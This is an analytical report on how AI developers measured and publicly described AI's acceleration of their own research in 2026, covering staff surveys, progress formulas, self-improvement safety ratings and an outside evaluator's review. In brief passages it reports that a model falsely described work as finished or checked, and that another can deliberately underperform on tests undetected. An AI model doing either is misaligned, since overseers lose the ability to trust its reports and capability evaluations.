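For example, a company might make ten equally important advances. Staff initially give AI 80% of the credit for each of four advances and 10% for each of the other six. A careful investigation would give AI 50% for each of the first four and 20% for each of the others. The table shows AI's share of the total credit after different checks, all of them accurate.

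| What the company checks | AI's share of the four "AI" advances | AI's share of the six "human" advances | AI's share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 10% | 38% |
| Only the "AI" advances | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Only the "human" advances | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| All ten | 50% | 20% | 32% |

Before any checks, the company's estimate is 6 points too high. If it investigates only the claims about AI, it corrects four errors but ends up 6 points too low, because the errors in the other direction remain. If it investigates only the advances credited to people, the estimate rises to 12 points too high.

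Even when nobody is biased, investigating a striking claim also tends to lower the estimate of AI's contribution. People may call a contribution "major" because it was large, because they overestimated it, or both, so the boldest claims will include an unusual number of overestimates. By the same reasoning, AI will often turn out to have contributed something to advances that seemed to have been made without it. Anthropic's finding that the early claims were exaggerated is therefore good evidence about those claims but weak evidence about AI's overall contribution.

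Pressure can affect the total by influencing which cases people investigate. Staff preparing a safety assessment have reason to examine a claim that AI made a major discovery, since it might mean that a model had crossed a threshold. They have less reason to reexamine a discovery that everyone credits to a colleague. Staff preparing a product launch might instead look for overlooked examples of AI's help. Both groups could report every case correctly and still reach very different totals.

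Anthropic also used a one-sided search to illustrate Mythos Preview's weaknesses. It looked through internal reports of problems with Claude and chose examples it considered representative. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial that still contained errors after the user had twice asked it to check the facts. This is a sensible way to explain why Anthropic did not think the model could replace a researcher, but it can't show how often the model fails, because people seldom file a problem report when the work goes well.

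Independent researchers can make the same kind of choice. In its 2026 survey, METR closely examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about the value of their work. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two others and had too little information to judge two more. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or output than in value.

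METR did not describe a similar review of the lowest answers, but this had little effect on its main results. It reported medians, which would barely change if seven of 349 people gave lower answers. Anthropic's count for Opus 4.6 was much more sensitive, because reclassifying five of 16 people reduced the share of yes answers from 31% to zero.

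## What Anthropic told different audiences in 2026

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic described AI's effect on its research in system cards, an essay and a risk report. It wrote the system cards and risk report mainly for people who judge whether its models are safe, and the essay for policymakers and the general public. The figures it reported are compatible because they measure different things, but the conclusions it drew from them are less consistent, especially in two documents it published five days apart in June.

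| Date | Document | Main audience | Quantity | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | System card for Mythos Preview | Safety reviewers | Productivity uplift | About 4x |
| April 7 | System card for Mythos Preview | Safety reviewers | Trend in model capabilities | 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as before |
| April 7 | System card for Mythos Preview | Safety reviewers | Progress multiplier | Below 2x |
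| June 4 | "When AI builds itself" | Policymakers and the public | Share of merged code written by Claude | More than 80% |
| June 4 | "When AI builds itself" | Policymakers and the public | Code merged per engineer per day | 8x the 2024 level |
| June 4 | "When AI builds itself" | Policymakers and the public | Staff estimates of their own output | 4x for the median of 130 people |
| June 9 | System card for Mythos 5 | Safety reviewers | AI-attributable acceleration | Well short of a sustained doubling |
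| July | System card for Opus 5 | Safety reviewers | AI-attributable acceleration | Below the threshold |
| August 14 | Risk report | Safety reviewers | Pace of internal research | Significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
| September 1 | System card for Mythos 5.1 | Safety reviewers | Effect on internal research | In line with current trends |

### How the April card explained a steeper trend

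In the April card, Anthropic tracked its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model scores highly by succeeding where most others fail. Anthropic included about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted its best models by date, fitted separate straight lines to the earlier and later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three dividing points and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

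The low end of that range is close to a doubling and the high end is far more than a doubling, so the trend alone could not show that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. Anthropic's verdict therefore depended on what had caused the change. The measurement was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's ability precisely and the size of the change varied significantly when Anthropic altered the data or the method.

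Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the company's pace. Only one, its interviews with the researchers behind the advances, concerns the cause of the steeper trend. Those researchers reported no significant help from AI, but the public can't see the details of the interviews.

Anthropic also argued that even if AI had made the trend steeper, the older models that helped build Mythos Preview were responsible, not Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought this reasoning was backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more. Anthropic was right that the trend could not be used to measure Mythos Preview's own effect, but that is no reason to expect the effect to be small.

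The same logic, however, supports Anthropic's conclusion about the past. Older models presumably helped less than Mythos Preview, so an upper limit on its effect also applies to theirs. Under Greenblatt's formula for converting labor into progress, the guess of about 1.55x for Anthropic's labor acceleration in April implies that overall progress was only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain even the 1.86 ratio. Outsiders can check this argument without seeing the interviews, but only if they accept the formula and the low guess.

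The last two reasons concerned Mythos Preview's contributions. Anthropic looked into early claims that the model had made major discoveries and found that its contributions were smaller than first claimed. Anthropic also calculated that the fourfold productivity gain reported in its staff survey would make overall progress less than twice as fast.

### Whether a doubling would take ten times the uplift

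Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or 40x if that uplift is the 4x in the survey. In a formula like Greenblatt's, this implies an exponent on labor of about 0.2 if all progress comes from research, since 40^0.19 is about 2. The implied exponent is about 0.25 if a third of progress comes from larger training runs, as Greenblatt assumes. Both are below Greenblatt's low value of 0.3.

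The table below compares these assumptions. Its last row uses another standard economics formula, in which faster staff cannot easily make up for a shortage of chips.

| Assumption | Overall progress at 4x labor | Overall progress at 40x labor |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's exponent, 0.55 | 1.75x | 5.4x |
| Greenblatt's low exponent, 0.3 | 1.3x | 2.3x |
| Exponent implied by Anthropic's estimate, 0.25 | 1.3x | 2x |
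| Greenblatt's weights, with labor and chips hard to substitute | 1.5x | 2x |

Anthropic and Greenblatt agree that a true 4x acceleration of labor would make overall progress less than twice as fast. Greenblatt's formula implies that labor acceleration would have to rise by only a third, to about 5.3x, for progress to double in speed, while Anthropic's estimate implies a tenfold rise. A single new model might achieve the smaller increase. A company that expects to need the larger one has much less reason to prepare for progress to double in speed soon.

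A shortage of chips could explain Anthropic's estimate. In the last row of the table, 40x labor only doubles progress because researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. But under that assumption, even unlimited labor would make progress only about 2.1 times as fast unless the company also got more chips. Anthropic does not seem to expect such a low limit. Its August risk report, in a passage quoted by thezvi, describes its most acute concern as something like a thousandfold to ten-billionfold "effective scaleup within a year." That is compatible with the limit only if automated research would also bring in far more chips or make each one far more useful.

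Greenblatt trusts the simpler formula only for increases below about 30x. That limit does little to support Anthropic's estimate, because the formula already gives overall progress of about 4.7x at 30x.

Diminishing returns may account for more of the difference. Anthropic assumed that each additional unit of research effort would achieve less over time, whereas Greenblatt's formula describes the pace at a single moment and leaves this out. A company that works faster for a whole year will use up its easier ideas sooner, so it will need more labor to maintain that pace. Anthropic did not publish its calculation, so outsiders can't tell how much diminishing returns matter.

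The survey answers may also have been too high. Suppose staff reported 4x in April when AI was giving them a labor acceleration of 1.55x, and they always exaggerated the gain over 1x by the same proportion. When the true figure reached 5.3x, they would report about 24x, or six times the April answer, which is not far from Anthropic's "order of magnitude." Greenblatt thought the estimate would be reasonable if Anthropic meant something like this, but wanted the company to say so.

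Greenblatt complained more broadly that Anthropic had published a potentially radical figure with almost no explanation. If the labor acceleration had truly been 4x, Greenblatt's median forecast for an AI milestone called Automated Coder would have dropped from four years away to about 1.3 years. Anthropic wrote that it took the survey result seriously and that the result matched its own experience, but it did not give the survey question or explain what it meant by productivity. The model was also not available to the public, so outsiders could not try it.

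Greenblatt thought 4x was very unlikely and that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5x. That is an impression, and 1.55x is a low-confidence guess, so these objections are better evidence that the 4x figure was unclear than that it was wrong. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the survey details and the views of leaders such as Jared Kaplan. Ideally, an outside group would question employees who understood the different meanings of uplift.

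Anthropic's June essay supplied some of these details, although it did not mention Greenblatt's objections. It said that the 130 research staff Anthropic polled in March had compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording should exclude work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. The April card had reported a geometric mean, an average that limits the influence of very high answers, so the two figures may come from the same poll. The essay did not explain the tenfold estimate or convert the answers into labor acceleration.

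### The essay and system card of June

In the essay, Anthropic was more cautious about the fourfold figure than it had been in the April card. It told the public the true uplift in March was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant. It also cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

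Anthropic also chose a lower figure for AI-written code than it could have, which suggests it wasn't simply trying to report the largest number. Its leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote at least 90% of the company's code, including scripts and experimental work. The essay's figure of more than 80% covered only code that Anthropic had merged into production and could trace to Claude.

Anthropic used two different baselines for the eightfold figure. In the essay's introduction, it compared its engineers' current output with the years from 2021 to 2025, but later it compared that output with 2024. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and began rising in 2025, so the choice of baseline affects the multiple. If engineers had merged twice as much code in 2025 as before, for example, eight times the 2024 level would be only 6.7 times the five-year average. This difference matters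 less than Anthropic's warning that lines of code measure quantity over quality.

On June 9, in the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that AI was meaningfully accelerating its work, but that the acceleration was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of overall progress. The benefit was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. Anthropic based this conclusion partly on internal measures of productivity, AI use and output. It kept most of these measures private for competitive reasons and noted that it had published some in the essay. The essay shows how much more code Anthropic was producing but does not estimate overall progress, so readers still had no way to check the claim about doubling.

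Anthropic argued in the essay that even if Claude never developed good research judgment, a conservative reading of the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration." In the card, however, the company found Mythos 5's performance "inconsistent with the type of compounding acceleration" that worries it most. The essay was about the company's work and where it might lead, while the card was about one model and a specific danger. But both addressed whether AI was speeding up its own development, and readers could come away with opposite impressions depending on which one they read.

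Anthropic also wrote in the essay that AI models are improving at an accelerating rate, but in the card that capability was improving at "roughly a constant rate." The essay used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, while the card used Anthropic's capability index. The time horizon had been doubling every seven months and was now doubling about every four.

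The Claude models that Anthropic named in the essay to illustrate this acceleration do not show it. Their time horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year, from about four minutes to an hour and a half, and three times in the second, to 12 hours. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and the first may have been behind its competitors.

The evidence for a constant rate was weak too. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview. Thezvi equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress, so the gain is close to what would be expected over the two months between the system cards. But the uncertainty range for Mythos 5 ran from 157.3 to 165.4, which includes the score of about 165 it would have reached at twice the normal pace. The difference between the two models is probably more certain than either score because they took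 many of the same tests, but one new model is little evidence of whether a trend is speeding up.

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as on the expected trend in some parts of the card and above the historical trend in another. Mythos Preview had jumped above the historical trend, and Mythos 5 was about as far above it. In April, Anthropic treated that jump as a possible change in the trend's slope. By June, it considered the jump a one-time step, after which progress had continued at the old rate.

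The documents also give different impressions of what holds research back. In the essay, Anthropic described most AI progress as incremental work of the kind Claude does well. In the April card, it had expected a dramatic acceleration to require either AI that could replace many senior researchers or an extreme specialized ability that staff would easily notice. The two views are compatible, because faster routine work can speed up research without doubling the rate of progress, but the essay makes a large acceleration seem much closer than the card does.

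Anthropic chose its examples to suit the purpose of each document. In the essay, it reported that Claude took about two hours to find the cause of a crash affecting tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken two or three days. It also reported that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another Claude model, rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May.

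For the system card, Anthropic searched 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 for mistakes that a competent researcher would not make. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. Anthropic picked examples partly for their severity, to show why the model could not replace its staff. It also included sessions of roughly median value, in which Claude mostly succeeded.

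One correction in the card made Claude look more capable. The essay had reported that Mythos Preview sped up a small training program 52-fold, but Anthropic found that differences in hardware had affected the test. On a fixed setup, Mythos Preview's speedup rose to 61-fold, and that of Claude Opus 4, a model from a year earlier, rose from 3-fold to 4-fold. The improvement from the older model to the newer one shrank slightly, from about 17-fold to 15-fold.

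### The August risk report and later system cards

In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5 and did not cross the threshold. The company went further toward acknowledging acceleration in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its internal research, though not yet to twice the speed it would otherwise have. Benzinga also reported that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI systems.

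A safety document can lead to headlines about acceleration as easily as an essay can. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research, and Benzinga put the same point in its headline.

Anthropic's wording implies that research was less than twice as fast, which by Greenblatt's formula would put labor acceleration below about 3.5x. That is lower than the 4x that staff had reported for Mythos Preview in the spring, even though Anthropic had somewhat stronger models by August. The staff may have overestimated the benefit, as Anthropic suspected, or faster work may speed up research less than Greenblatt assumes.

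The report also gave outsiders scores from CoBench, which thezvi describes as an Anthropic test of how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems the company has already solved. Mythos Preview got 54.8%, Mythos 5 got 50.3%, and the internal Model 2 got 62.8%. Anthropic excluded problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which lowered that model's score. It thought a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

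CoBench provides a clearer record than the judgment of one senior employee, which Anthropic had mainly relied on in April. But a model that can diagnose old problems may be unable to choose worthwhile new ones. The test is also weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research overall, because AI can do that without replacing anyone.

Anthropic described a doubling of progress as a possible early warning that would come before the danger arrived. It did not attribute the jump in capabilities at Mythos Preview to AI. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile Anthropic's nearly straight trend line with its acknowledgment that AI was making research faster. One possible explanation was that progress had become harder, but Mowshowitz thought this was a stretch. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post about the report, instead described the growth in capabilities as faster than linear.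 The two descriptions may differ only in how much weight they give to the jump.

If research is getting harder, AI may be making up for a slowdown even when the trend line for overall progress is straight. A straight line is therefore less reassuring than Anthropic suggested in April, when it reasoned that AI could not be accelerating progress if overall progress was not accelerating. In July, Anthropic stopped counting AI offsetting a slowdown as crossing the threshold. The threshold now fits the measurement better, but the trend line still can't show how much slower research would be without AI.

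In September, Anthropic wrote in the card for Mythos 5.1 that the model's ability to accelerate internal research was "in line with current trends." This could mean that AI's contribution was stable or that it was growing at the usual rate. The phrase gave outsiders no figure, whereas METR's October assessment put progress at about twice its earlier pace.

### Whether the emphasis followed the audience

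Anthropic's omissions from the essay are the clearest sign that it changed its emphasis for the public. The essay was about how much AI was speeding up AI development, which Anthropic wrote could not be measured by public benchmarks. In April, the company had estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and within five days after publishing the essay it described the acceleration as well short of a doubling. The essay mentioned neither conclusion. A policymaker judging how much time was left to respond would have found the progress multiplier more useful than the amount of code.

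Anthropic could have left the multiplier out of the essay for innocent reasons, since it is uncertain and takes some effort to explain to a general audience. Anthropic also warned that speeding up one part of a process often moves the bottleneck elsewhere, and gave the example of human code review, so a careful reader could infer that overall progress had not become eight times as fast. But including the estimate would also have made the essay less striking, and the published documents don't show which of these considerations mattered.

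Anthropic emphasized different quantities to different audiences, but there is no sign that it gave them different values for the same quantity. The difference between audiences is smaller than one would expect if the company had reported high numbers to the public and low ones to safety reviewers. Its April system card included the fourfold survey result and a trend that might have been more than four times as steep as before, both of which made it harder to argue that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic then told the public that the survey result was probably too high.

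People who repeated the figures introduced their own errors, which did not always overstate AI's contribution. Goldstein, for example, described the essay's 80% as the share of all code that Anthropic generates. Anthropic's leaders had put that share at 90% or more, so the policy audience received a figure that was too low. If Anthropic had repeated its April estimate of overall progress beside the eightfold code figure, readers like Goldstein would have had a direct reason not to treat the increase in code as a measure of overall progress.

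## What OpenAI and Google have reported

OpenAI set itself public deadlines for automating research. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an AI assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal by its own measurements.

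Three days earlier, OpenAI had launched its GPT-6 Astra model with a bigger claim, which Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. On the same day, OpenAI rated Astra below the High level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. Within one week, OpenAI had given the public two reasons to think AI was transforming research and given safety reviewers a reason to think the change had not yet gone very far.

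### What the "intern" can do

OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate. On a generous reading, a system that completed one in five three-day tasks would qualify, though a manager would expect more of a human intern.

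Over the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Many of the agents' successes therefore included some of a researcher's own work. This doesn't contradict the definition, since human interns need help too. The text of the post gives no success rate for tasks lasting several days.

OpenAI's later figures show that in October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. If success kept falling by the same proportion with each doubling of task length, a rough estimate is that agents would complete about 20% of tasks that take a person three working days. The true rate could be quite different, because the pattern may not hold for longer tasks and researchers can step in to help agents finish some tasks they would otherwise fail.

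For the September post, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This may have raised the success rate, because agents probably do better when success is easy to recognize and they can check their own work. The omitted tasks might include some where a researcher gave up on the agent and did the job by hand, leaving no clear outcome in the records.

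### What an agent workday is worth

In the most quoted figure from its September post, OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labor. In the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported this as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people worked. But OpenAI had counted how long agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours pursuing a mistake adds a full workday to the total. eWeek interpreted the figure more carefully, as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

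Kahn also wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems. OpenAI had reported falling attendance at several teams' sessions, but only one team had stopped holding them. Both mistakes made AI's contribution look larger than OpenAI had claimed.

The progress multiplier implied by 3.1 agent workdays depends on how much an agent achieves in a day. The table below applies Greenblatt's formula to the August figure and to the 5.7 agent workdays per researcher that OpenAI reported for October, keeping the number of chips fixed. This calculation treats agents as if they made every employee faster, which somewhat overstates their effect because adding workers usually helps less than speeding up existing ones.

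| Value of an agent workday compared with a person's | Overall progress in August | Overall progress in October |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 50% | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 100% | 1.8x | 2.2x |

The August figure is therefore compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a doubling. OpenAI did not convert it into a progress multiplier, and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its metrics, because the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time as AI does the rest. It also wrote that the findings fit a broad impression among its staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress," a weaker claim than readers might infer from any of the numbers.

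OpenAI's other activity measures have similar problems. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then. In mid-August, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost a customer more than $600. This figure is a good measure of how heavily researchers relied on agents, but doubling OpenAI's prices would have doubled it without changing any research.

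Posts in a channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support declined during 2026, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the requests had moved. This is better evidence that agents had taken over some human work. Researchers who get an answer from an agent don't have to wait for a colleague, and the colleague can do something else. But waiting for support is one bottleneck among many, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents produced.

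### The November report

OpenAI followed up on November 18 with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which divides its evidence into inputs, process and outputs. Agent use is an input, and outputs include code, experiments and a capability index. Separating these makes it harder to mistake heavy AI use for faster progress.

In October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures exclude cases where a person stepped in, so they are easier to interpret than the successes in the September post.

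These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers delegate a tenth of their work and agents complete 46% of that tenth, agents have done less than 5% of the total. Anthropic instead estimated the share of all its AI research that Claude was leading, which grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision, and Anthropic relied partly on Claude's own ratings. Because the 46% and 26% figures have different denominators, they can't be used to determine which company has automated more.

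Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026) reported in the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. A company that gave agents equal numbers of both tasks would have an overall success rate of 52%. If it switched to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to about 66% even if the agents had not improved.

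A change of this kind probably doesn't explain the whole increase at OpenAI. Agents succeeded at 23% of all two-to-four-hour tasks in March. In October they succeeded at 25% of inference-code tasks, apparently one of their weakest areas. If the two rates cover tasks of similar length, October's agents would have been expected to do slightly better than March's even if all the March tasks had been inference code. Better models must then account for some of the improvement, but the figures don't show how much.

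The spread in success rates also affects overall progress. If every project needs some inference code and agents usually fail to write it, faster monitoring will leave people spending a larger share of their time on that code. Agents that succeed at 79% of one activity and 25% of another may therefore speed up research less than agents that succeed at 52% of both.

OpenAI came closest to measuring the benefit itself with a survey of 101 people. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If that was the most they would give up, 60% of the team with the agents would be about as good as the full team without them, which implies a parallel labor acceleration of about 1.67x. By Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would be at most about 1.2 times as fast.

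The survey answer also implies that an agent workday is worth roughly 12% of a human one, which is near the top row of the table. At 1.67x, agents do about two thirds of a person's work for each researcher who remains, and they run for 5.7 workdays to do it. This estimate relies on a hypothetical question, and respondents may have been comparing frontier agents with slightly older ones instead of with no AI, in which case the full benefit of AI would be larger.

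*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, pointed out another contrast in OpenAI's data. Code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. Anthropic published a similar code figure in June without an estimate of overall progress, whereas OpenAI included both of its figures in the same report.

According to the comment, OpenAI's report should lower confidence in METR's estimate for Anthropic, because the two companies' models are close in ability and AI that nearly doubled Anthropic's pace should have sped up OpenAI a lot too. The comparison is reasonable, but the number of experiments a company runs doesn't directly measure its progress. Researchers who use agents to catch mistakes in experiments before running them may learn more from the same number, and a company that is short of chips can't run many more even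 with better agents. Anthropic may also use its models better than OpenAI uses its own.

OpenAI's interviews with researchers suggest that AI's role changed from one model to the next. Interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop." One had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas. These accounts have the same weakness as Anthropic's interviews, because people were judging AI's part in their own work, but here at least some of them credited AI with an important contribution.

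### Why OpenAI rated Astra below High

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, but below High for self-improvement. OpenAI based the self-improvement rating on five kinds of test. It had introduced these with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because older tests had become too easy or contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

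| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix real bugs from OpenAI's experiments |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open-source model within five hours |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Compete on 72 machine-learning problems |

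Astra beat Sol on the debugging and NanoGPT tests, and performed strongly at writing low-level code. Debugging is the only test whose description mentions a threshold for High. The 41 bugs in that test had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix, and Astra's score of 78.05% corresponds to fixing 32 of them. OpenAI wrote that this was below the threshold and that research debugging was "not fully solved."

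It's debatable whether a model has to solve nearly all of these problems to be as useful as a mid-career research engineer, OpenAI's standard for High. Somebody eventually fixed each of the 41 bugs in the test, but one engineer might not have been able to fix them all. The test is also small. If the bugs were a random sample of those that researchers encounter, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 88%.

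OpenAI has good reasons not to treat the other tests as proof of a High rating. It notes that NanoGPT uses a small training setup and doesn't show that a model can design and run a frontier training run. But it acknowledges that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra, when told to, can deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. There is no sign that it did so here, but a low score is weaker evidence of limited ability when a model can fake one.

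OpenAI was more cautious about cyber and biological risks than about self-improvement. It restricted Astra in August, before confirming the Critical cyber rating, and treated the model as High for biology as a precaution, although further laboratory studies might show that this was unnecessary. For self-improvement, the card reports that Astra did not reach High. It describes outside testing of Astra's biological and cyber abilities, but none of its ability to speed up AI research.

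### Whether the two OpenAI claims can both be true

The "intern" announcement and the rating are compatible. OpenAI's definition of an intern requires only that a system can do certain tasks, and it allows for frequent supervision. The High level describes a benefit comparable to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer, who does more than an intern.

The distance between them may be small, however. In the November survey, the median answer implied that agents were worth about two thirds of a colleague to each person remaining on a team. If respondents had been willing to give up 50% of their team instead of 40%, the figure would have been one full colleague. An average colleague isn't exactly the engineer OpenAI has in mind, and the threshold compares current help with 2024. Even so, a ten-percentage-point difference in a hypothetical answer could separate a model below High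 from one that has reached it.

OpenAI rated Astra in September, more than two months before the survey. During that time, the value of the median researcher's daily agent use rose from about $600 to $2,400. The same rating would therefore be harder to defend for the models available in November and the way researchers were using them by then.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI used different evidence for the two claims. It cited its staff's use of agents when it declared the intern goal met, but based the rating on tests. The High threshold concerns help to researchers, so records of real use are at least as relevant to it as a set of 41 bugs. Axios also reported that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model. The self-improvement section of the card doesn't discuss such evidence.

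This choice didn't lower either number, but it kept the more impressive evidence out of the assessment where it might have mattered. OpenAI may have made it because test scores are easier to compare across models. OpenAI also had little to gain from a low rating, since a High rating would have required only security controls that it already needed for other reasons.

Restrictions on research may disrupt it less than they appear to. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra on August 7, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning with models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline. OpenAI probably lost some valuable experiments, but much less computing time than the 59% drop suggests.

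### Google's code figures and safety findings

Google's best-known measure is the share of its new code that AI writes. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that this was more than a quarter in October 2024 and well over 30% in April 2025. Chan and colleagues later cited 50%. Investors can easily follow this trend, but it is a weak measure of the pace of research.

Pichai gave a more useful estimate in a June 2025 podcast interview, saying engineering speed had increased by about 10%. The two figures are consistent. If engineers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI instantly writes 30% of that code, they save 9% of their time and work about 10% faster. If AI writes half of the code, they work about 18% faster. Investors heard the larger-sounding figure, but Pichai also gave the smaller one publicly.

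In its November 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google concluded that the model had not reached the company's research-automation threshold. This is compatible with the code figures, but an investor who had heard only those figures could not have predicted it.

Google went further with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 by publishing data on how its models perform on internal tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these data with OpenAI's and with forecasts based on METR's time horizon. The article's ratios imply that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI, whereas an extrapolation from benchmarks had given 26.7 hours.

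Naam concluded that influential forecasts badly overestimate what AI can do in real work. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but its size depends partly on the required success rate. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, so a 50% standard would put their time horizon at around two or three hours instead of 12 minutes. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Agents that reliably handle only short tasks can still save a lot of time if researchers have many such tasks.

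Such data could influence Google's safety decisions, because its framework lets the company judge a model partly by how much the model has accelerated its research. A 9-minute horizon would make it seem natural to find that a model is below the threshold, while a code share of 50% might make that finding surprising. Google can defend both numbers, so the main question is whether it would give the same weight to internal data suggesting that a model had crossed the threshold.

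### Whether funding changes the claims

Google can pay for much of its AI research from its own profits, so if developers made large claims mainly because they needed outside capital, Google's claims should be more modest than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Pichai's 10% estimate fits this prediction, and so does the contrast between Google's code figures and OpenAI's launch slogan.

Google can pay for its research from profits instead of raising money, but it still has reasons to overstate AI's contribution. It has shareholders to impress, and it chose its earnings calls to announce how much code AI was writing. It also sells AI coding tools and computing services to businesses, so it has the same reason as its competitors to present its own engineers as satisfied customers.

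OpenAI's behavior fits the prediction less well. Although it had filed for a share offering in June, it published data showing that its agents failed at most inference coding and that experiments per researcher had leveled off. In Naam's view, OpenAI set the standard for this kind of disclosure and Google appears to be following it, while Anthropic has not released data of the same quality. Anthropic and OpenAI have both depended on investors, so funding can't explain why one disclosed more than the other. A better explanation may be that OpenAI wants rules requiring every developer to track its own progress toward self-improvement, which gives OpenAI a reason to show that it can follow them.

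## What outside evaluators can check

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide which of their internal figures to publish. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied AI's contribution to Anthropic's research and saw many figures that Anthropic had kept private, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the study. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

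### METR's October assessment

Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

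The date each model became available to most Anthropic employees was one of the most useful facts. An outsider who follows only public launches misses the period when employees are already using a model for research, and misses any model that Anthropic never releases.

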